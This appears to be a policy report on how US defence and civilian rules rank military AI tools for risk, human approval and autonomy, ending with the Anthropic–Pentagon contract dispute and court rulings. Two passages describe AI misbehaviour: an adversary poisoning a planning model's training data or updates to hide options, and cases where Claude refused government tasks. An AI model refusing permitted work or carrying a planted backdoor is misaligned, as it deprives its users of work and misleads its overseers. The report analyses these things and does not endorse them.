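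They recommend giving the network less control instead, so that it needs less analysis. To study how, they invented a system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient. An AI planner sets the route, and an image-recognition network steers each robot over the last stretch. Handing a package to the wrong person would be a catastrophic mishap.

The value of this advice depends on what the designers add. For the robots, they could add a lock that opens only when the recipient enters a code. Engineers can analyse an ordinary lock thoroughly, and it would work even if the network had picked out the wrong person. The designers could instead have someone watch a video feed and press "confirm". That might lower the rank by as much, but the resemblance that fooled the network could also fool the watcher.

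People may also trust the system too much to be good safeguards. In Nagy and Sivapragasam's list of people with a stake in an AI weapon system, the safety engineers know that they lack proper tools for assessing the AI, but the service member who uses the system "assumes that AI system is safe".

Three years later the problem remained open. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel (2024) described current safety requirements as "likely not adapted" to systems with AI. She works in the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which was revising its own criteria for severity, software control and the amount of analysis. Her office expected to assess tools ranging from simple aids to systems whose decisions a person can override. It did not yet expect to assess systems that nobody can override.

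Mutuel recommends supplementing the usual methods with system-theoretic process analysis. Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each step. They then consider four ways a control action can be unsafe. At the bridge, the officer might fail to stop a tank that is too heavy, or might send one across. He might give a safe order too late, after the column has left, or leave an old order in force after a flood has weakened the bridge.

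This method treats the officer as part of the system, so engineers have to ask why he might make a mistake, for example because of his training, the screen layout or a lack of time. That addresses the main weakness of the matrix, though Mutuel calls the method only a partial solution. She also warns that the method depends heavily on who takes part, and wants the people who operate and maintain the equipment represented as well as its engineers.

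### Who assigns the index and accepts the risk

*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), from the armed services' software safety authorities (JS-SSA), describes how to assign the index. Engineers break the system into functions, record what would happen if each one failed, and rate the severity. They then trace the functions that affect safety to particular pieces of software and give each software function an index. The developer, usually a contractor, does most of this under a safety plan that the government approves.

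JS-SSA warns that a programme will probably fall short of the safety requirements if its contract doesn't specify the necessary work. A programme with no contract may be even more likely to fall short. For example, a naval officer who builds a flight-scheduling tool with AI in one morning has no contractor's safety plan and perhaps no safety engineer, so nobody may ever assign the tool a criticality index.

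With formal approval, organisations can also change the scale. The Air Force's Arnold Engineering Development Complex (AEDC) uses its own software matrix and labels the control categories A to E. Local versions can suit the work better, since a wind tunnel has different hazards from a fighter jet, but the resulting indexes may not be comparable between organisations.

A programme can leave the required analysis unfinished if someone accepts the risk. Unfinished work counts as a high risk at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. The programme manager must decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a service's senior acquisition official accepts high risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones.

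The planning aid's lower rank therefore affects who must agree to its risk as well as how much analysis it needs. A representative of the system's future users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, but not a medium one. If the bridge aid has index 3 and its analysis is incomplete, the programme manager can accept the risk without any user's agreement. That approval covers the risk of fielding the tool, not any particular bridge rating or code change.

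### Mission loss

DoD Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks*, is mainly meant to stop foreign intelligence services and other adversaries from sabotaging a military system through its design, components or software. A function is mission-critical if compromising it would make the system less effective at the core mission it was designed for.

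Engineers identify critical functions through a criticality analysis. They list the system's missions, break each one into the functions it needs, and trace those functions to specific hardware and software. They then judge what would happen to the mission if an adversary compromised each part. They also look for parts that perform no critical function but could give an attacker a way into one that does, such as a maintenance port connected to the same network. The analysis becomes more detailed as the design matures.

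The Pentagon's guidance for protecting programmes sets four levels, based on how compromise would affect the mission. At Level I, the mission would fail completely. At Level II, it would be degraded significantly, and at Level III only partly or to an acceptable degree. At Level IV, the effect would be negligible. Programmes concentrate their protection on Levels I and II. They can ask intelligence analysts to check a supplier, examine parts for tampering, test the software for weaknesses or redesign the system so that it depends less on one component.

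A function can rank highest on this scale and lowest on the safety scale. Suppose a fault in the software that stores a reconnaissance drone's pictures makes them all unreadable. The drone lands safely and nobody is hurt, so the software criticality index is 5. But the flight's only purpose was to take those pictures, so the function is Level I for the mission. Conversely, a bomber can complete its mission with a faulty ejection seat, but the fault could kill the crew.

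A function's level depends on whether the mission would survive if the function failed or were tampered with, and it isn't automatically lowered because a person stands between the function and the mission. If a planning tool goes offline and the staff can plan by hand, the loss might be only partial. But the damage could be much greater if an adversary quietly alters the tool so that it always hides the best route, because the staff won't know that they need to plan by hand. An adversary could attack a language model inside the tool this way through its training data or an update from its supplier.

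A high mission level brings more protection for the software and more scrutiny of its suppliers, but it doesn't by itself require a person to approve what the software produces. A commander might have to approve a plan from a Level I tool, but that requirement would come from Army planning rules rather than the tool's level.

### Type of use in civilian government

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the President, ranks AI by its use. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The office presumes that certain uses qualify, such as controlling the safety functions of a dam or deciding whom to hire.

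Each agency ranks its own uses of AI. For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer people affected by the decisions a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. If it can't meet these requirements, it must stop using the AI for that purpose unless its chief AI officer has waived the unmet requirements for that particular case.

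Human oversight does not always require a person to approve every output. An agency might have a person decide every dismissal but only monitor the software that controls a dam's floodgates, with a fail-safe in case the software goes wrong. In some cases, waiting for approval would take too long to help.

The phrase "principal basis" is open to argument, as are the control categories in the safety standard. If a model scores 400 job applicants and a manager reads only the top ten files, the score determines the result for the other 390. The agency could still argue that the manager's interviews were the principal basis for the hiring decision, which would be true for the person she hired but hard to defend to the applicants whose files she never opened.

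M-25-21 excludes AI that an agency uses as part of a national security system. Under federal law, these include systems involved in intelligence, the command and control of military forces, or weapons, and systems that handle classified information under special protection. Systems critical to military missions also count, but routine business systems such as payroll and personnel management don't qualify on that ground.

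At the Pentagon, a tool for ranking job applicants can fall under M-25-21, while Maven and a tool for planning a brigade's river crossing almost certainly do not. A general-purpose site such as GenAI.mil is harder to place because people use it for both personnel work and staff estimates. Whether AI counts as high-impact depends on its use, but the memorandum's exclusion for national security systems depends on the system. If the Pentagon treated the whole site as a national security system, ranking applicants on it could fall outside the memorandum, even though the effect on applicants would be the same.

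### The 2024 framework for national security

The Biden administration tried to fill this gap in October 2024 with the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It applied to AI in national security systems, where it prohibited some uses, classed others as high-impact, and set separate safeguards for uses that affect federal personnel.

The high-impact uses included classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when this could affect their safety or liberty. They also included deploying malicious software that AI could write or rewrite without human oversight, with a risk of unintended effects. Agencies had to assess the risks of a high-impact use, test the AI under realistic conditions, train its operators and ensure appropriate human oversight. As in M-25-21, oversight did not always require a person to approve each output.

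It is unclear whether the framework still applies. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review all actions taken under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his own policy. Revoking the order did not automatically cancel the framework, which rests on a separate national security memorandum. But a programme office would be unwise to rely on the framework without checking that the White House still considers it binding.

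If the framework no longer has any force, a model that recommends dismissing a civilian clerk might need an impact assessment under M-25-21, while one that recommends a target would have no equivalent government-wide tier. Weapons policy and the law of war would still apply to the targeting model, but this is a strange result if the tiers are supposed to reflect how much harm a decision can do.

### Section 1533 and a possible common scale

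Section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to form a team from across its organisations to assess and oversee AI models. The team must develop a common framework for judging them, with governance that matches the risk of each use. A model would presumably need fewer checks when summarising meeting notes than when helping to choose targets.

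The team had to be formed by June 2026, and the framework is due in June 2027. Public announcements don't make clear how much the team has done. Instruction 8430.01, issued between the two deadlines, lets each part of the department design its own review of AI-written code, so the Pentagon does not seem to have settled on a common scale yet.

Existing rankings differ on whether human approval should lower a tool's tier. The team could follow the safety standard and lower the tier when a person makes the final decision, but suppliers would then have a strong reason to add an "approve" button, whether or not anyone has time to use it properly. Or the team could rank the decision by its consequences and count human approval as a safeguard only after a test shows that reviewers catch the tool's errors. That would cost more, but the rank would depend on how well the review works.

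The existing and planned rankings differ in what they require once a function reaches a high tier:

| Ranking | What triggers a high tier | Who assigns it | Human approval or more testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software criticality index (MIL-STD-882E) | Severe possible harm combined with a high degree of software control | The developer's safety engineers, under a plan the government approves | More analysis and testing; an official must accept any remaining risk, but nobody has to approve each output |
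| Mission criticality level (Instruction 5200.44 and its guidance) | Compromise would defeat or seriously degrade the mission | The programme's engineers | More security testing and supplier checks; no approval of outputs |
| High-impact AI (M-25-21) | The output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety | The agency that uses the AI | Testing and suitable human oversight, which may include approval; excludes national security systems |
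| High-impact AI in national security (2024 framework) | A listed use, or one with comparable risks | The agency that uses the AI | Testing and human oversight, if the framework still applies |
| Risk-based governance (section 1533) | The risk of the use, on a scale due in June 2027 | Depends on the framework | Depends on the framework |

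## Decisions on force and nuclear weapons reserved for people

None of those rankings reserves the decision to attack for a person. The main US rule on that subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select targets themselves and weapons that attack targets a person has selected, from guided missiles to armed drones. It bans neither kind and doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

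### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government explained that the right level can differ between weapons and situations. For example, an operator might choose each target, or a commander might use his judgment once, when he sends a weapon into an area where he expects to find only enemy vehicles.

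An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. Suppose an operator sees eight enemy tanks on a road and fires a missile that homes in on them. She chose that group, so the missile is semi-autonomous even if its software picks which tank to hit. If she instead sends the missile into a valley to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

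After an attack, it can be hard to tell whether the weapon was autonomous or semi-autonomous. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. A New York Times investigation, reported in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), found that people had directed the drone to the station and that its software then chose what to hit, apparently the propane tanks. Under the US definitions, the drone was autonomous if its operators left the choice of target to the software, and probably semi-autonomous if they had already decided to attack the station.

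Most autonomous weapons need approval before formal development from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. These officials check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and keeps each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input.

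The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. By then the officials need evidence instead of plans. Testers must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, operators must be able to understand its controls, and lawyers must have completed their review. These approvals don't cover any particular attack, and the commander must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement when using the weapon.

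A later change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets needs a new review if it goes substantially beyond what the officials approved. An AI-written update to a drone's recognition software could therefore need a human reviewer's approval under Instruction 8430.01 and the senior officials' approval under this directive. The senior officials will review the update only if someone in the programme first recognises that the change is substantial.

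Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they target only equipment and either defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks or protect deployed drones. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are exempt too. If twenty missiles reach a ship within a minute, an officer approving each interception would have three seconds per missile. Under the exemption, she can instead monitor the system and switch it off if it goes wrong.

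In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. A waiver doesn't remove the requirement to allow for human judgment. Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notification of these waivers and adds legal reviews to an earlier law about approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

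Some Pentagon leaders used to treat the review as a bureaucratic barrier to building any autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare. The department revised the directive in 2023. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office that receives requests for review, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Breaking Defense reported. Unclear approval rules may discourage projects that they don't forbid.

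### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rule. If an unpublished version exists, Congress should know about it, because the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of changes to the directive within 30 days.

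AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the memorandum's call for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This protects a commander's authority but does not necessarily require the commander to approve each attack, since he could use that authority to let software choose targets for hours.

The Pentagon's plans for targeting also leave room for less human approval. It revised its targeting doctrine in April but didn't publish it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter that envisages AI starting actions, as people do now, while people monitor them. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for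 clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can also imagine AI determining what to hit, but AP quotes him as saying that people must first be confident it will use violence only where they intend.

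The Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security has almost certainly lapsed. It accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, and Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, reports that NSPM-11 rescinds and replaces that memorandum and associated guidance.

### Why a planning tool can fall outside the directive

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. It clearly does not cover the language model that suggests ways for a brigade to cross a river, because the model only makes recommendations, which officers have to turn into orders. The directive also excludes unarmed vehicles and autonomous cyber capabilities, even though a cyber operation can do serious damage.

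Targeting software is harder to classify. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with all the related equipment, people and services they need. A lawyer could argue that a program supplying a missile's targets is related equipment. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons even includes weapon systems that identify possible targets, alert an operator to them or rank them by priority. But if the program runs in a headquarters and works with many different weapons, the Pentagon can more easily treat it as a separate decision-support system.

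Suppose an image-recognition model sometimes mistakes a fuel truck for a missile launcher. If engineers put it in a drone that attacks whatever the model recognises, the senior officials must approve the drone twice. If they put the same model in a headquarters tool, the tool adds the truck to a list of launchers, an officer approves the list, and a pilot drops a guided bomb on the truck. The directive covers the bomb but may not cover the model that misidentified the truck.

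CSIS would treat a whole chain of AI software as its own weapon system if the chain combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* instead favours tightening the current definitions, partly because people confuse semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons and "agentic warfare".

The CSIS proposal would bring the headquarters tool under the directive's rules on realistic testing, understandable screens and operator training. The tool might not need a senior review, since it would count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selected each target. The Pentagon would also have to decide whether an officer who accepts the top ten names on a ranked list counts as having selected them.

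### Whether existing law is enough

The law of war already binds the people who order an attack, whatever software they use. They must distinguish military targets from civilians, call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive, and take feasible precautions such as checking old intelligence. The commander is responsible for the result. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which apply to planning tools as well as weapons, also require its personnel to use appropriate judgment and care. A special approval rule for advisory software might cover every digital map in a headquarters and could delay tools that make attacks more accurate.

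Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes taking that responsibility. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

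No AI was involved in Ramos's mistake, and his judgment failed although all his sources agreed. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision, because he believes software can match patterns but can't judge intent among civilians and hidden enemies at close range. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as the open ocean. His mistake shows the value of having software inform the person, but it doesn't show that a person would judge better than software.

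Ramos also knew who had reported the movement and could have asked a sniper what he saw. A commander with a ranked list may have nobody who can explain why a building is on it. An honest mistake is not usually a crime, so it might be that nobody is criminally liable for a strike that better testing would have prevented.

The law of war requires precautions, but it does not specify how often a targeting tool may be wrong, who must test it or what its display must show. Directive 3000.09 and its supporting standards address testing and displays for weapons. This gap could matter a great deal for planning tools because one tool can influence hundreds of attacks a day, as the Iran campaign suggests. Existing law seems adequate for deciding who is responsible for an attack, but not for making sure the tool was good enough to rely on.

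### Informing, deciding and executing a nuclear launch

Officers and machines inform the decision whether to use nuclear weapons by detecting missiles, judging whether an alarm is real and preparing options. The President makes the decision. Crews then carry out the order by checking that it is authentic and launching the weapons.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed the United States to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This commitment assumes that the President makes the decisions themselves. The review did not define "in the loop", so it left open whether a human must approve each of these actions or may only monitor some of them.

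A false alarm shows why the first of these acts matters. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, could not order a launch. His job was to inform his superiors, and he told them the alarm was false. He was right. The satellites had registered reflected sunlight as missile launches. If software had passed the warning straight to the Soviet leaders, people would still have made the decision, but without hearing from the officer who doubted the evidence.

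Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping made a narrower commitment in November 2024, affirming the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. For example, software might combine radar and satellite data, estimate a 94% chance of an attack, and show a president only one possible response. If the president ordered that response, a human would have controlled the decision, as the two leaders promised. But the United States would have broken its 2022 commitment if no officer had assessed the warning.

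Congress put part of the principle into law in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2025. The act makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks on orders from command authorities and the principle that people must take positive action to execute a presidential decision. The provision is a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

Biden's 2024 framework went further by prohibiting agencies from using AI to remove people from the acts the 2022 review covered. That ban has presumably lapsed with the rest of the framework, and AP's account of NSPM-11 does not mention a replacement.

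| Text | Informing | Deciding | Executing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human in the loop for critical actions | Assumes the President decides | Human in the loop for critical actions | Policy, which a later administration can change |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered | Political commitment, not a treaty |
| Fiscal 2025 defence act | Not expressly covered | Assumes the President decides | Positive human action; protection for checks on orders | Statement of policy in law |
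| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 text | Not covered; no ban on AI in nuclear targeting | AI may not decide to launch or detonate | Not expressly covered | Proposal |

The Senate committee's ban covers any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June 2026 would also ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left out the targeting ban.

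Planners do much of this targeting in peacetime, matching weapons to targets and preparing options that a president may later have only minutes to consider. If software discarded an option that would kill far fewer people, the president would choose from the rest without knowing about it, much as the brigade commander never heard of the railway bridge. The committee's ban would not prevent this. But a broad ban on AI in targeting could also stop planners from using AI to check their estimates of civilian deaths.

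### What the Senate committee would put into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorization bill on 10 June 2026. The draft's framework for autonomous weapons and military AI, which the Republican majority accepted, mostly follows a bill that Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier. It also uses much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had made separate proposals. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

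| Subject | Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Senate committee's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels" of it | Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels"; commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Means of intervention | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off; operators of supervised weapons can stop an attack | Human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and fail-safes that allow manual control |
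| Records of target selection | Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology and data sources; no express duty to log each selection | The system must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection |
| Incidents | Monitoring for changes that could cause failures; no central repository | A repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Senior review | Pentagon policy | The law would require it |

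The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary describes a review process for "autonomous weapon systems and AI capabilities". "AI capabilities" could include planning tools, depending on how the final law defines the systems it covers. If the law covers only weapons, the headquarters program that lists a fuel truck as a launcher could remain outside the new rules too.

The duty to keep records would be especially useful for targeting tools. After a mistaken strike, investigators could see which photograph the software used, how old it was and which warnings the software produced. The "logic" of a neural network is harder to record, but engineers could save the inputs, the scores, the model version and the options it rejected.

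The Pentagon would learn from near-miss reports about faults that people caught in time. If an officer removes a school from a target list, nobody is hurt and there may be no investigation, but the same tool could list another school the next day. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, because forty from one command and two from another might mean that the first has worse software or that its officers check more carefully.

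The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The committee's bill also covers AI in everyday military work. The Pentagon would have to set up a department-wide system for using AI agents "at scale and speed", write security standards for agents, and assess whether relying on AI is eroding essential military skills. The bill would also standardise the armed services' risk-management process for authorizations to operate, to speed up secure software delivery.

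### Where the fiscal 2027 bill stands

The House has its own bill. Its Armed Services Committee approved a version on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The full House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). The framework for human judgment, target records and incident reports comes from the Senate committee, and the House vote did not endorse it. Negotiators from the two chambers can change the framework or drop it in exchange for something else.

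Congress was still working on the final version of the bill on 28 November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* (2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain after elections that will give Democrats control of both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, which the parties were also disputing, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

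None of these proposals becomes law unless both chambers pass the same text and the President signs it or Congress overrides his veto. If the chambers don't pass the bill before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it expires and would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

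## Contract terms between AI suppliers and the Pentagon

Congress has not settled how much human approval military AI needs, but suppliers can propose their own requirements in contracts. Anthropic tried to keep two limits on how the Pentagon could use its model Claude. The Pentagon rejected them, declared the company a supply-chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems. OpenAI reached an agreement on different terms, and its published clauses on human approval mostly repeat rules the Pentagon already had.

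### How a contract can require a person's approval

The simplest method is a usage policy, which lists what the customer agrees not to do. According to CBS News, Anthropic's policy for the US government let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but required people to make any decisions on military targets. That was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows some weapons to select targets automatically.

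The Pentagon could have broken this rule without Anthropic noticing. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the policy was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the department used the model. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring can't block a reply.

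A supplier can also train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a separate program, called a classifier, that detects and blocks them. These technical safeguards work even if the user ignores the contract, but they are poorly suited to checking for human approval. A request to rank twenty buildings by military value looks the same whether an officer will study the list or a program will pass it straight to a drone.

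Audit rights in a contract could let someone inspect the records of human approval. If the logs showed that an officer approved ninety targets in four minutes, an auditor would know that she spent an average of less than three seconds on each. The auditor would need a security clearance, though, and would usually arrive after the strikes.

In October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard contract clauses to carry out President Trump's order on "unbiased AI". MeriTalk reports that suppliers may have to document their models and provide a way to report outputs that seem to violate the order's principles of accuracy and ideological neutrality. A supplier has 15 business days to answer a written notice of an apparent violation. None of the duties MeriTalk describes requires a person to approve a model's output.

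A contract and military policy can require different things. Suppose a contract requires a person to approve every target, while policy lets a commander send drones to attack any tank in a valley for an hour. A commander who does this has obeyed her orders, but the department has breached its contract. The supplier can complain, sue or perhaps terminate the contract, but only after the attack. The commander may never have seen the contract, so its limit protects nobody unless someone turns it into an order or a software setting. If military policy is stricter than the contract, she must follow the policy.

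### The two limits Anthropic kept

The limits were in place for about two years before they caused a dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, mostly through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

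The dispute began that autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to Judge Lin's account of the undisputed facts, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In his January 2026 strategy memorandum, Hegseth ordered similar wording in every department contract to buy AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

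Anthropic gave different reasons for the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, a model could turn location records from a million phones into a daily log of each owner's movements, a task no team of analysts would have time for. The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

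Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. In an internal memorandum, he described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

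Both descriptions could be fair. Anthropic was offering to relax a ban, which it could have presented as a concession. But to a ship's captain with missiles a minute away, having to call the company would amount to a veto.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and essential to the department.

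### The designation and the removal order

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that current AI could not handle some uses safely and reliably. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a broad ban, and that no punishment would change its position.

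The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only customers who used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. Michael had emailed him that morning to say "I think we are very close here" about the latest draft contract.

By 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. US forces kept using Claude against Iran during the phase-out.

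### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, which both let it exclude a supplier but define the risk differently. Judge Lin blocked the measures before her with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war and gave less weight to one company's financial losses.

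| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk at issue | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | A supplier may "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Free-speech claim | Accepted | Rejected |
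| Effect | Strikes down this designation and the wider ban on contractors | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

Judge Lin decided that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The only written justification for the measures was a four-page memorandum that Michael completed after Trump and Hegseth had announced them. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. But the government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Judge Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

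In considering what Anthropic could do before deployment, the D.C. Circuit majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved them. At the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, some refusals happened because staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

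The majority's concern is stronger than Michael's original one. Anthropic replaces a deployed model by supplying a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use, but testing could miss a rare refusal. If a model refuses one wartime request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 such requests has only about a one-in-ten chance of including a refusal.

The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront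 enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a report carried by Formosa Deportiva.

Her reading seems better suited to a law about supply-chain security. Almost every software company controls how it designs its product, so the majority's definition gives the Pentagon wide discretion over which disagreements count as risks. But the majority's reading has a practical advantage, because a commander whose software won't perform a task has the same problem whether the supplier meant well or not.

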